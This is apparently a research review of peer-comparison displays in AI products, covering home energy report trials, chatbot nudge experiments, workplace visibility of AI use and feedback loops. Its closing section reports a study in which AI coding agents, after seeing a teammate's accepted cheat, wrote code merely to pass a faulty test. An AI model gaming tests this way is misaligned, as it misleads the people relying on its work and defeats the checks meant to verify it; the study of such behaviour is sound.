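Claims about "people like you" need a figure for a subgroup, which is harder to estimate than one for the whole population. According to *Population Fidelity* (2026), models were more accurate than a baseline that ignored demographic information in only 157 of 4,440 subgroup scores. A company can get better estimates by giving the model real data. Bang and colleagues found that, for a demographic or political group, the strongest model was as informative as responses from 27 members of the group, and from 163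 members once its prompt included the result for the whole population.

Models also tend to make different countries look alike. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, compared four models' estimates with ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The models put the differences between societies at less than half their measured size, and their estimates often matched only weakly which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their ratings for the United States, and for the fourth the United States was the second closest. A user in Nairobi who reads that "most people" think something rude may therefore be seeing a model's estimate of what Americans think.

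### What people approve of and what they do

Most of this evidence concerns opinions, but a chatbot that mentions how often people exercise or check its answers is making a claim about behaviour. A model that is good at judging what people find appropriate may still be wrong about how common the behaviour is. Cialdini and colleagues distinguish injunctive norms (what people approve of) from descriptive norms (what people do). *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tests models on each separately, first on whether it is right to report someone and then on whether people do.

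Models may wrongly assume that people behave as they should. According to *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), models overestimate how often bystanders step in when someone breaks a social norm. In most situations people do nothing, which is often also the appropriate response.

Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, looked for a more general pull towards the ideal. They asked GPT-4 for the average amount of something, such as hours of television a day, then for the ideal amount, then for the first number that came to mind. In 24 of 36 categories, the spontaneous number fell on the ideal side of the average. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 32 of the 36 spontaneous numbers lay between 2 and 6, including 3.7 for the calories in a day. The model was apparently picking small numbers, which would tend to fall on the ideal side because the ideal was often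 zero. In a more convincing test, they gave the model 100 people's weekly hours on an invented hobby, and in some versions added grades that rated more hours as healthier or less healthy. The model reported the average accurately, but its spontaneous answers moved towards the better grades.

An assistant that overstates how many people save for retirement or exercise every day makes an ordinary user seem to be behind. Newer models may make this error less often, but it would matter if it persists, because Beshears and colleagues found that learning about better-prepared coworkers led some employees to save less.

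### What the law requires

Consumer law treats a statement about other customers much like any other factual claim. In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce, and the Commission expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. The European Union's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices prohibits false information likely to lead the average consumer to make a purchase or similar decision they would not otherwise have made.

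A company that tells customers "most people on your plan upgrade" without having counted takes an obvious risk under either law. A chatbot that misstates how often people exercise, while selling nothing, is further from the cases lawmakers had in mind, so a company should not rely on the law to define what is acceptable.

### Checks before showing a figure

1. Where did the figure come from? Someone should be able to name the records behind it. If nobody has measured the behaviour, the assistant can give its advice without mentioning other people.
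2. How old is it? A slightly old measurement is usually better than a fresh guess. For 44 poll questions that a pollster repeated within five weeks, Bang and colleagues found that the earlier result was worth 286 respondents, while models working without it were worth 18 to 86. The display should still give the date, because AI use can change a great deal in a year.
3. Who is in the group, and how many are there? Microsoft's minimum of 20 is a sensible starting point for privacy, but a group of 20 can still give an erratic figure.
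4. Does the wording match the statistic? For the five users above, "the average user sends 10 messages a day" is true and "most users send 10 messages a day" is false.
5. How uncertain is it? If ordinary weekly variation can move someone from the 40th percentile to the 60th, a weekly rank is mostly noise, and a rounded figure for a whole quarter would be more honest.

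## Adding approval, advice or a conversation

A designer with a fair comparison group and an accurate figure can show the figure alone or add a sign of approval, a reward, advice or a chatbot the user can reply to. Opower's American trials tested the chart, rating and tips as a package. Later researchers tried to separate their effects, usually by changing one part for a random share of recipients.

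### Approval

The San Marcos faces and Allcott's comparison of "great" with "good" left it unclear whether approval stops light users from using more. The clearest evidence since then comes from Italy. In 2016 an energy company began emailing reports it had designed with Opower to 418,178 customers, and withheld them from a random 46,345. Each report compared the household's electricity use with the average of 100 similar neighbours and with the most efficient 15 percent of them. Households in the efficient group got three thumbs up and the word "excellent". Others that used less than the average got two and "good", and the rest got one and "you can do better". Customers had to follow a link to see tips.

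The reports cut electricity use by 0.35 percent in the first year, far less than in America. Italian homes use less electricity to begin with, and an email without tips may also have less effect than a letter with them.

Researchers analysing the programme compared households just either side of each cut-off, as Allcott had done. Over the three months after a report in spring 2018, households that narrowly earned the third thumb used less than those that narrowly missed it, by 1.2 percent of an average home's use. The gap was still there a year later. The previous report had produced a gap of 0.9 percent. A second thumb made no reliable difference.

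Their explanation is that the chart and the thumbs conflict for light users. A light user learns from the chart that the neighbours use more, which could make using more seem normal, while the thumbs are praise for saving. Stronger praise then helps to outweigh the chart. For a heavy user, both the chart and the thumbs are already reasons to cut back, so a little more praise adds nothing. The evidence for heavy users is weaker. Depending on the method, the estimated effect of the second thumb ranged from a 0.49 percent increase in energy use to a 0.56 percent cut, and neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero.

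The spring report also included one of two sentences, assigned at random. Half of its 256,487 recipients read that more than 80 percent of the company's customers take action to save energy (a descriptive norm). The other half read that saving energy is an important value for more than 80 percent of customers (an injunctive norm). Both figures came from a survey of about 3,000 customers.

On average the two sentences worked equally well. But among households with three thumbs, those that read about what customers do used less electricity than those that read about what customers value. The difference was almost 1 percent of an average home's use, or nearly 2 percent of these households' own use, since they use only about half as much as the average home. It lasted at least 18 months. The third thumb also had a much larger effect alongside the sentence about behaviour (2.4 percent) than alongside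 the one about values (0.1 percent). People who already have approval seem to respond more to a fact about other people's efforts than to further approval.

Every recipient in that mailing got one of the two sentences, so the comparison shows which was better but not how either compares with no sentence. Every report also had at least one thumb, so the Italian programme, like Opower's, cannot show how a chart alone affects light users.

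Disapproval could have another drawback if people who dislike being judged stop reading. Bhanot (2019), in *Isolating the Effect of Injunctive Norms on Conservation Behavior*, tested this on more than 40,000 Californian households that received messages about their water use. Messages with a judgement encouraged saving, and Bhanot found no evidence that either praise or criticism made people less likely to look at later messages. Heavy users may still resent the comparison itself, as Costa and Kahn's figures on opting out suggest.

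The effect of showing people their rank is harder to soften. *Rank and Response* (Bhanot, 2015) reports an earlier experiment in which 5,180 households in Castro Valley, California, were sent mailers about their water use, some of which showed the household's rank among its peers. Presenting the rank as a competition removed the boomerang effect among low users, but it discouraged high users and the households that came last. An office leaderboard is usually a competition too, so it could also discourage whoever comes last.

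Companies can also make approval easier to earn. WaterSmart, which sends home water reports, put a smiling green drop on the reports of efficient households, a yellow one on those in the middle and a frowning red one on those above "average". According to *Do Pecuniary Incentives Crowd Out Social Pressure?* (West, Fairlie and colleagues, 2018), the company set "average" at the 55th percentile of use, so most homes counted as better than average. This spares some people a frown, but the wording doesn't match the statistic. A company that wants to criticise fewer people can reserve the frown for the heaviest users and describe that group accurately.

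### Money

List and colleagues tested what money adds to a comparison by randomly assigning one group to get Opower's reports with an offer of points for saving electricity, and another to get the reports without the offer. Members earned points for using less electricity than in the same month a year earlier, after adjusting for the weather. At local prices, the points were like a 14 percent subsidy. Members got a $1.50 bonus for joining and earned about 60 cents a month.

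Only about 5 percent of the invited households joined, most of them after follow-up emails. Averaged over all invited households, the scheme increased the saving from the reports by about a fifth, or roughly a quarter of a percentage point. Dividing that average by the share who joined, List and colleagues estimate that members cut their use by a further 5 percent.

That estimate assumes that the invitation changed nothing for people who ignored it. But invited households that never joined cut their use by about 30 percent more than households that got only the reports. If the invitation and emails reminded them to save, the estimate credits members with some savings that non-members made, and 5 percent is too high. Members also earned points in any month when their use fell, even by chance or because they were on holiday, and lost none when it rose.

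Economists had worried that payment would weaken the comparison by making saving energy seem like a small, unattractive deal rather than a matter of doing one's share. List and colleagues found no sign of this, but there were signs of it in other trials. Sudarshan (2017), in *Nudges in the marketplace*, found that weekly reports with peer comparisons cut summer electricity use by 7 percent among households in India. Another group got the same reports and also gained or lost money depending on how their use compared with their peers'. Adding the money eliminated the saving, according to the University of Chicago's summary of the trial, which has the same title. *Do Extrinsic Incentives Undermine Social Norms?* describes a trial with electricity customers in Quito, in which adding economic incentives to normative messages did not strengthen them and may have weakened them.

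Fines had no such effect in Burbank, California, where West and colleagues studied nearly 17,000 households. WaterSmart's reports were saving 76 gallons a week per home when the city began using its meters to detect illegal garden watering automatically and threatening offenders with fines. Within a week, the share of homes that had ever received a warning rose from about 5 to 39 percent. The warnings cut water use by 29 percent among households that only just qualified for one, and the reports still saved 75 gallons a week per home.

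The money depended on different things in these trials. In India, people gained or lost money according to their position relative to their peers. In Burbank, the fines did not depend on the neighbours, and List and colleagues' points depended on a household's own past use. This difference could explain the results, but the trials also differed in country, season and size of payment, and nobody has deliberately varied the link between money and comparison. Until someone does, it seems safer not to pay people for their rank.

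### Advice

General advice has a poor record. Ferraro and Price (2011), in *Using Non-Pecuniary Strategies to Influence Behavior*, ran a trial with a metropolitan water utility and more than 100,000 households. Messages that included a comparison with other households cut water use more than technical advice alone or advice with an appeal to the common good. *Neighbors, Knowledge, and Nuggets* reports that social norms cut energy use by about 6 percent whether or not the household also got information on how to save.

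Language models make it cheap to replace general tips with advice written for one person. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, tested this on 233 students in dormitories at Tsinghua University in Beijing. ("LLM" stands for large language model.) After a four-week baseline, a chatbot on the messaging app WeChat sent each student a message once a week for five weeks, from December 2024 to January 2025. The researchers randomly divided the students into three groups:

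- The text group (77 students) got a link to a written report on their electricity and hot-water use.
- The image group (78) got the same report as a picture in the chat.
- The advice group (78) got the picture and a suggestion written by a model, with a scene from daily life in which to try it and an everyday equivalent of what it would save.

All three reports compared the student with participants of the same gender and level of study. Because every group received this comparison, the trial measures what advice adds to it but not the effect of the comparison itself.

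The system based its advice on the student's profile, recent use, earlier suggestions and replies, and on a library built from 3,219 public documents about saving electricity and water. A researcher checked every suggestion for safety before it was sent.

| Group | Electricity (kWh per room per day) | Electricity saved against baseline | Hot water saved against baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text report | 2.58 | 14.1% | 4.3% |
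| Image report | 2.53 | 16.0% | 11.5% |
| Image report and advice | 2.03 | 32.4% | 14.1% |

The advice group used 0.56 kilowatt-hours less per room per day than the text group (p = 0.014). Its saving rate was 18.3 percentage points higher. The gap opened within two weeks and then stayed about the same size. The difference in saving rate for hot water was 9.8 points, with weaker evidence (p = 0.087).

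The image group is the better benchmark for advice, since its report looked the same. Compared with that group, advice made a difference of about 16 points for electricity but fewer than 3 for hot water, and the hot water difference could easily be due to chance. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because turning off an unused light is easier than giving up part of a hot shower.

The trial has other limits. Students read their own meters and typed the figures into the chat. A weekly check flagged fewer than 1 percent of the electricity entries it could compare, but nobody else took the readings. After the researchers removed students with too many missing or implausible entries, 169 of the 233 remained in the electricity analysis. Each meter covered a whole room, including any roommates who were not in the trial. The messages ran for five weeks of one winter, and the only later evidence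 is a survey three months afterwards, in which students reported their own behaviour. The researchers tested the advice as a package, so the gain could come from the tailoring, the vivid scenes or the novelty of longer messages. No group received a standard list of tips, so the trial can't show whether the model was needed.

Writing the messages cost about $8 per student, and they saved about $2 of electricity and water. Li and colleagues expect the cost to fall as models become cheaper.

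### Why 18 points and 2 percent are different measurements

Households that got home energy reports in the early Opower trials saved about 2 percent compared with households that got nothing. The Beijing trial compared two groups that both got reports, so it makes no sense to add or rank the two figures, or to conclude from them that advice from a model works nine times as well as a home energy report.

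The percentages also have very different bases. The Beijing rooms used about 3 kilowatt-hours a day during the baseline, and the American homes about 30. Measured in electricity, the two savings are almost the same:

Beijing: 0.56 ÷ 3.0 = about 18 percent

Opower: 0.62 ÷ 30 = about 2 percent

An American family that got such advice would be unlikely to save 18 percent, or 5.4 kilowatt-hours a day. Much of a family's electricity runs appliances that a student's room may not have, such as a fridge, and advice about a desk lamp would not reduce the electricity they use.

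The participants differed too. Most Opower households did nothing to enrol. The Beijing students had volunteered, were paid and reported their meter readings every day, which probably made them think about electricity more than a letter would. Their five-week trial also fell within the period when Allcott and Rogers saw the strongest reactions to a new report.

The Beijing estimate is imprecise. Based on the published p-value, the data are consistent with any saving from about 0.1 to 1.0 kilowatt-hours a day, or roughly 4 to 34 percent of the baseline. The trial is decent evidence that advice helped these students save electricity, but it gives little indication of how much advice would help anyone else.

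### What people say they will do

Some of the same researchers had earlier tested the idea with a questionnaire. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,416 valid responses from university students. One group saw no message, another saw a sample report with usage figures and a peer comparison, and a third saw the same with advice from a model. Their average ratings of their intention to save water and energy were 3.63, 3.79 and 3.93 out of 5, respectively.

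According to the abstract, the advice surpassed traditional nudging by 88.6 percent. That figure is a ratio of two small gains, since the report raised the students' intentions by 0.16 points and the advice raised them by another 0.14. The study did not measure whether the students' consumption fell.

The students also ranked the model's suggestions as the least important part of the message, and most ranked the usage statistics first. In the later trial, which used meters, the suggestions accounted for the difference in electricity use. A product team that relied on a survey of which features users preferred might have removed them.

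### Advice in the voice of a peer

A chatbot can also present its advice as what other people do. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, examined this with 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India, whose jobs include advising families on childbirth and vaccination. The workers saw mock-ups of four chatbots that gave the same information in different ways. One simply stated it, one cited a share of local health workers, such as "84%", one told a story about a fellow worker, and one quoted the health department.

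Each worker compared the chatbots in pairs and chose the one she preferred. She then read sample answers, half of them deliberately wrong, and said whether she would follow them. In one of the harder scenarios, a mother wanted to give birth in a clinic and her family objected. The correct advice was to keep counselling the family, and the wrong advice was to stop.

| Voice of the chatbot | Times preferred, out of 61 | Would follow correct advice (harder scenarios) | Would follow wrong advice (harder scenarios) |
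|---|---|---|---|
| Plain information | 22 | 85.7% | 53.3% |
| Share of local workers | 36 | 71.4% | 80.0% |
| Story about a fellow worker | 53 | 93.8% | 100% |
| Health department | 11 | 88.9% | 7.1% |

The workers liked the storytelling chatbot best and accepted every wrong answer it gave in these scenarios. They liked the official one least but rejected nearly all its wrong answers. In interviews, some said that the formal tone made them stop and compare the advice with what they knew, while a colleague's experience seemed like evidence in itself.

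Part of this may have a simpler explanation. The workers had trained on official guidelines, so they could recognise a false claim about them, but they had no way to check one about what 81 percent of their colleagues do. If so, an official voice would give less protection to people who don't know the rules, which includes most users of a general assistant.

The voice that cited a percentage most resembles a peer display. With it, 12 of 15 workers would have followed wrong advice in the harder scenarios, compared with 8 of 15 with plain information. A difference of four people is weak evidence, but the direction is concerning because a made-up percentage may make a wrong answer more credible. Wadhwa and colleagues call their measure behavioural because the workers had to decide yes or no. However, the workers were only stating what they would do based on a picture of a chat, with no patient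 involved and no chance to ask the chatbot anything.

### A group of agents

In *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change*, Feng, Song and colleagues (2025) used AI agents as the peers. Participants discussed giving to a children's charity in an online chat with five agents. Before and after the chat, each participant chose how much to give, from nothing to $5, knowing that the researchers would deduct it from their payment. Some participants chatted with agents similar to them in age, gender, ethnicity and occupation, and the others chatted with agents that were not similar to them.

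Average donations rose from $0.23 to $1.04 among people who talked to similar agents, and from $0.16 to $0.38 among those who talked to dissimilar ones. Eight of 13 people in the first group gave more after the conversation, compared with 4 of 16 in the second. Several participants said they felt pressure, and one wrote, "I felt if others are doing it, I should do the same."

The agents had no money to give, so none of them was giving, and the researchers had designed the group's apparent agreement. This is a pure case of an asserted display, and it still seems to have worked on some people.

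Because the experiment used real money, it comes closer to measuring behaviour than the questionnaire or the health chatbots did. But it had only 29 participants. It also had no group that spent the time without agents, so a second request for a donation might have raised the sums by itself. The agents argued for giving, so the experiment can't separate the pressure of their example from the quality of their arguments. The comparison between similar and dissimilar agents is fairer because the researchers assigned people at random, though a few generous donors could change a result of this size.

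### What to add, and when

Approval is easy to add, and the Italian results suggest that it helps most with people who are already doing better than their peers. A display that shows such a user the average should also make clear that their own level is better. This works only if the company has decided which direction is better. Putting "excellent" beside a high token count would repeat the leaderboards' mistake.

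People who compare badly with their peers need something they can do about it. The Beijing trial supports giving specific advice, with the assistant using what it already knows about a person's work to suggest one change. "You check fewer spreadsheets than your colleagues" is more useful when followed by a way to check the totals in the open file. The case for such advice is strongest when the change is small and easy, as with the students' electricity, and weaker when it takes effort or makes people less comfortable.

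Offering money can wait until approval and advice have failed, and any payment should depend on the person's own outcome, measured in a way that is hard to inflate.

In a chat, the assistant should give the comparison's measured figure and its source separately from its advice, so that a user can doubt one without doubting the other. It should not invent a colleague to make a suggestion more appealing. In health, money and other matters where a wrong answer does harm, a reference the user can look up is safer than a story about someone like them, even if users prefer the story.

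Most of this evidence comes from trials on electricity and water use and a few small experiments with chatbots. No trial seems to have randomly assigned users of an AI product to see a comparison of their use with other people's alone, with approval, with advice or not at all. There is also no good test of whether advice written by a model works better than a short list of standard tips, or whether it would work as well without the comparison. Conversation is the least studied part. In these experiments, the students mostly received messages, the health workers looked at pictures, and the agents were there to persuade. None tested what happens when a user can ask who the other people are and get a true answer.

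## What changes when the comparison comes from an AI assistant

A home energy report is a private letter about something the household pays for by the unit, and the company that sends it is often under pressure to sell less. A peer comparison in an AI assistant may be about a service with a flat monthly fee, come from a company that wants to sell more, and be visible to the user's manager. Each difference is a reason to expect AI users to respond differently from households. The table lists these differences with a rough judgement of how much confidence the evidence deserves.

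| Feature | Home energy report | Peer display in an AI product | What the difference predicts | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the reader | Each unit adds to the bill | Often a flat fee, or the employer pays | Weaker response to a message to use less | Low |
| Rivalry | A neighbour's use does the reader no harm | Classmates or colleagues may get ahead | Stronger pull towards more use | Moderate |
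| Visibility | Private | Managers and colleagues may see the figure | People adjust the number to please whoever is watching | High for the reaction, low for its direction |
| Sender's interest | The utility often has to cut use | The provider usually gains from more use | Companies choose displays that favour more use | Moderate |
| Feedback | Slow, with small effects | The figure can update at every visit | Errors in the figure build up | Certain as arithmetic, unknown in size |
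| Reader | A person | Sometimes an AI agent | Stronger response to signs of approval | Moderate for the models tested |

### Who pays for the extra use

A household that uses less energy after a home energy report also lowers its bill, so the energy trials can't easily separate the effect of the comparison from the effect of wanting to save money. Cherry, McEvoy and Mohr (2025), in *Promoting Energy Conservation*, tried to separate them by sending the same messages to residents who paid for their electricity and to residents whose rent included it.

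The researchers worked with the electricity utility in Boone, North Carolina, a university town. About once a month for most of an academic year, residents of off-campus apartments got the usual comparison with average and efficient neighbours by text and email. Residents of 237 apartments paid for electricity by the unit, and the other 120 apartments had it included in the rent. In each group, the researchers randomly chose some apartments to get no messages.

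Among residents who paid for their own electricity, those who got messages used 4.7 percent less than those who did not. Among residents whose rent included electricity, those who got messages used 0.9 percent more. Electricity use varied so much between apartments that neither figure was reliably different from zero, so these results do not establish that comparisons work only through the bill. When the researchers analysed all the apartments together, the effect of the messages differed by 5.3 percentage points between the two kinds of apartment, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 30 percent of the time. They calculate that the trial had only a 14 percent chance of detecting a true saving of 2 percent.

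Three earlier studies of student housing also found no reliable effect on residents who did not pay by the unit. They were small too, and none included paying residents, so they add only a little evidence.

In 37 of the Boone apartments, someone other than the tenant, such as a parent, paid the electricity bill. Before any messages went out, these tenants used about as much electricity as those whose rent included it. Their situation resembles that of employees whose company pays for their tokens, although a reviewer of the paper pointed out that students with rich parents may care less about electricity.

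If money does matter, a comparison meant to reduce AI use will have less effect on someone with a flat-rate subscription than a home energy report has on a household. A comparison meant to increase use asks for more of the subscriber's time but doesn't raise their bill. The energy trials provide almost no evidence about such comparisons, because no utility was trying to get people to use more.

Some AI customers pay by the token, and for them the energy results may be a better guide. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026) proposes a score for comparing how efficiently organisations use AI coding tools. Its data cover 39 organisations, whose spending over 120 days ranged from $85 to $118,000. An organisation near the top of that range could save a substantial amount if the comparison revealed waste. However, the reference group consists of 78 accounts that chose to appear on a public leaderboard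 of token use, and people who volunteer for such a leaderboard probably use more tokens than most.

### Falling behind other users

Unlike a neighbour's electric heater, a classmate's AI subscription might put others at a disadvantage if teachers mark students against one another. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, studied this worry among parents of 13- to 18-year-olds.

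In the main experiment, 993 American parents stated the most they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their child, worth $60. They answered four times, supposing that 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of teenagers in their state used AI tools. The researchers then compared the answer for the percentage closest to the real one with a randomly drawn sum. Parents whose answer was higher than the sum got the subscription and the others got the money, so it was in their interest to answer honestly.

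On average, parents would pay $1.83 more for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of other teenagers using AI. An increase from 20 to 80 percent raised the amount they would pay by about $11, or more than 60 percent.

About half the parents had also read about an experiment in which students with unrestricted access to AI later did nearly 20 percent worse on a reasoning test without it. These parents became more pessimistic about AI's effect on skills, and 57 percent of them preferred a world in which no student used it, compared with 44 percent of the other parents, yet they would pay just as much for the subscription. In follow-up experiments, parents did not think better of the AI when more teenagers used it. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that the usage figures worked through social pressure and that parents did not take popularity as evidence of quality.

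This is the closest evidence on how a peer figure affects demand for AI. It probably overstates the effect of a real display, because each parent saw the percentage vary between questions, which may have suggested that their answer should vary too. The outcome was also a purchase, which is weak evidence of how much the child would then use the assistant.

In a real product, the effect of a peer comparison depends on what people already believe. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) surveyed students at a liberal arts college. On average, the 474 students in this comparison guessed that 64.5 percent of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork. Of the same students, 62.0 percent reported using it at least occasionally for any purpose. The share who regularly used it for schoolwork was presumably lower, so the average student was probably overestimating it.

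If so, showing these students an accurate figure could ease the pressure to use AI. Groups that used AI more also guessed higher, perhaps because people judge from those around them, so the heaviest users might be the most surprised by the accurate figure.

### Who can see the figure

In many workplaces, someone else can already see an employee's use of AI. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) describes dashboards from Microsoft and Salesforce that report how much staff use AI tools, and notes that the dashboards can show a manager that use is low without showing why.

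Being watched can make people use AI less. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers on Upwork to sort images into categories. They classified each image, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise their answer. A human resources specialist would review their results, and 30 percent of the workers would be invited back at double the pay. For a randomly chosen control group, the specialist saw only each worker's accuracy, while for the rest the specialist also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer.

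Workers in the control group switched in 30.5 percent of cases, compared with 26.2 percent for workers whose switching was visible. The second group was also less accurate, at 76.4 percent compared with 79.1 percent, because they turned down good advice. All the workers knew that the specialist had instructions to judge them only on how accurate they were likely to be in the same AI-assisted job. Telling some of them that the specialist knew about their strong record on Upwork did not help.

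Their fear had some basis. When Almog rehired workers to rate others, they marked people down for using AI, even though they would earn more for accurate ratings. Three extra uses of the AI's advice lowered a rating slightly more than one wrong answer did.

*Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026) tested whether people would pay to punish AI users. People first earned bonuses of up to £1 by counting emojis in pictures, and some could press a button to see a language model's answer. Then 491 other people in Britain each received 40 pence, which they could keep or spend on reducing those bonuses. Each penny spent took five pence off a bonus, and the spender gained nothing.

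On average, participants destroyed 36 percent of the bonus of someone who had used the model for all five pictures. They also destroyed about 10 percent of the bonus of people who had not used it at all, so reliance on the model accounts for roughly 26 percentage points. The median participant destroyed 20 percent at full reliance. People who claimed not to have used the model lost slightly more than people whose records showed that they hadn't, so a company can't assume that replacing usage records with self-reports would protect anyone from suspicion.

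Counting emojis is an extreme case, because pressing the button completes the task. Colleagues may be more tolerant when a model helps with a report that still needs a person's judgement. But someone who would be proud to see "top 5 percent" in private may still have good reason not to show it to colleagues.

Other experiments suggest that the response depends on what counts as normal in the workplace. *Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025) asked 245 people to imagine being a new consultant who has to write a market analysis. The consultant notices that the boss, or in other versions the colleagues, usually go to either an AI tool or a senior analyst for advice. The consultant then uses one of the two, the client dislikes the report, and the participant rates their regret about the choice from 1 to 5.

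People who had used AI reported regret of about 4.3 where asking an analyst was normal and 3.9 where using AI was normal. People who had asked the analyst reported about 3.2 in both cases. An AI-friendly norm therefore reduced regret after a failed use of AI, but didn't remove the extra regret. Regret was 0.16 points higher when the norm came from the boss than when it came from colleagues, a difference small enough to be chance. Nobody in the experiment chose whether to use AI, so the link to behaviour is a guess, based on the idea that people avoid what they expect to regret.

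Colleagues can also increase use. According to LeadDev's *AI-coding agents spread through peer pressure, not mandates* (2026), Microsoft engineers had 216 percent higher odds of trying a new AI coding tool when more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same manager's manager used it. At those odds, a 9 percent chance of trying the tool would become about 24 percent. This was not an experiment, and some of the difference may arise because engineers in the same part of a company do similar work, so the same tools often suit them. Continued use depended on whether the tool fitted their work.

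Almog's freelancers cut their AI use, while the staff on Meta's and Amazon's leaderboards inflated theirs. Both groups may have been doing what they thought observers would approve of. If that is right, a peer comparison that others can see will change behaviour more than a private one, and a designer can't predict the direction of the change without knowing how people in the workplace view AI.

### What the sender gains

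Cherry and colleagues note that climate policies have led American utilities to spend billions of dollars a year on programmes to cut energy use. Home energy reports are part of that effort, and the utilities that send them are trying to sell less energy.

An AI provider usually gains when customers use more. Heavy users are more likely to renew or upgrade, and customers who pay by the token pay more. But under a flat fee, each extra message raises the provider's computing costs and brings in no money, so the provider may not want its heaviest subscribers to use more.

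A trial registered in May 2026 shows how the sender's interest can affect what researchers measure. In *Moving Laggards*, Alfaro et al. (2026) planned to study about 10,000 employees of one of Europe's largest banks. Randomly chosen employees would receive emails encouraging them to use AI, and some of them would also be offered training. The investigators include staff of the Spanish bank BBVA and of OpenAI. Their main outcome is the number of messages each employee sends with OpenAI's tools. Perceived usefulness and time saved are among the exploratory outcomes, which depend on a voluntary survey.

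Companies have little evidence that a rise in AI use is a benefit. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) found no peer-reviewed study of how spending on tokens relates to engineering results across developers or organisations. One of the closest studies counted engineers' interactions with Microsoft's Copilot assistant and found that they completed 40.5 percent more code changes in their weeks of heaviest use than in weeks without it. Busy weeks would produce more interactions and more code changes, so the figure doesn't measure how much the assistant contributed.

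The sender's interest is likely to affect small decisions, such as which accurate figure to display and which end of the scale to call "great". Microsoft's external Copilot benchmarks, which leave out the average, are consistent with this, though a company might also choose high figures to set an ambitious goal. Users who notice the interest may discount the message, which would weaken its effect, but none of these experiments measured by how much.

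### When the figure changes what it counts

A peer display can change the behaviour the company counts for the next one. Suppose the five users who send 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30 messages a day again move a tenth of the way towards the figure shown, but the company now recalculates the figure and shows it again after each move.

If the company shows the true mean, the mean stays at 10, but everyone moves a tenth of the way towards it each round. After ten rounds the lightest user sends 7.2 messages and the heaviest 17.0, although the display includes no information about how much use would be good for either of them.

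Now suppose the company overstates the mean by an amount b. Perhaps it counts two automatic messages a day that no user wrote, so b is 2. Everyone aims too high. If a is the fraction of the way that users move, here 0.1, then:

new mean = old mean + a × b

The mean rises by 0.2 each round indefinitely, because the company adds the same error to each new mean. The table compares this display with others the company might use.

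| What the five users see | Mean after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true mean | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| The true mean plus 2 | 10.2 | 12.0 | 20.0 |
| The true mean plus 20 percent | 10.2 | 12.2 | 26.9 |
| A figure of 12 that nobody updates | 10.2 | 11.3 | 12.0 |
| The true mean, but only users below it respond | 10.4 | 13.7 | 22.7 |

An outdated figure does less damage here than a current one with a constant error, because users stop adjusting once they reach the outdated figure. In the last row, the mean climbs towards the heaviest user's 30 without any error in the figure, because the display makes light users feel behind and leaves the heaviest user content.

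Real people would not drift for ever, because they have limited time and a limited number of questions. If each user also moved a tenth of the way back towards their usual level every round, an overstatement of 2 would raise the mean by 2 and no further. The energy programmes have a feedback loop too, because households that receive a utility's reports are often one another's neighbours, but reports that cut use by 1 or 2 percent hardly change the next average. An AI product could have a stronger loop if its users respond more, and with daily updates it can go through 50 rounds in under two months.

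Experiments on popularity have shown such loops. In 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts described Music Lab, a website where more than 14,000 visitors could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. The researchers randomly assigned visitors to nine groups. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands, while the other eight also saw how often earlier visitors in their own group had downloaded each song. The counts made the popular songs more popular and the unpopular ones less so, and different songs came out ahead in different groups. Quality still mattered, as the songs that did best without counts rarely did badly in the other groups.

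In 2013, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor published a similar experiment on a news site where readers could vote comments up or down. They gave randomly chosen new comments one false upvote. The next reader was 32 percent more likely to upvote those comments, and their final scores were 25 percent higher on average. Readers tended to correct false downvotes, so the feedback loop was stronger for upvotes.

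These visitors were choosing between songs and judging comments, and nobody told them how their own behaviour compared with other people's. The experiments show that a displayed count can reinforce itself, but not how fast this would happen with someone's daily use of an assistant.

A comparison that isn't based on any measurement could become true because people respond to it. If an assistant told millions of people that users check about three answers in ten, those who check more and those who check less might both move towards that figure. A later survey might then find that people do check three in ten, and nobody would know whether the figure was right when the assistant first gave it.

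### When an AI agent reads the comparison

Some people now let AI agents shop, read email or manage subscriptions for them, so an agent may be the one that reads a claim about what other customers do. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested 3,600 agents, based on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in a simulated online grocery. Each agent chose one of two products in each of six categories. Some agents saw a label saying that one product in each pair had the highest customer satisfaction. For others, the shop had already selected one of the two.

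Without any prompting, agents chose the target product half the time, as the design ensured. They chose the product with the satisfaction label 96 percent of the time with the model's reasoning off and 98 percent with it set to high. More reasoning made agents less likely to accept the preselected product (86 percent, down from 92), but no less likely to choose the labelled one.

Following the label is reasonable, since the products in each pair were ordinary groceries and customer satisfaction is a fair reason to prefer one. The experiment doesn't show whether agents would have paid more or accepted a worse product to follow the crowd. All six models also have newer successors.

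Agents can copy their peers' behaviour even when their instructions forbid it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Agents could submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code just to pass it. When agents could see a record in which a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent when the record held only honest work.

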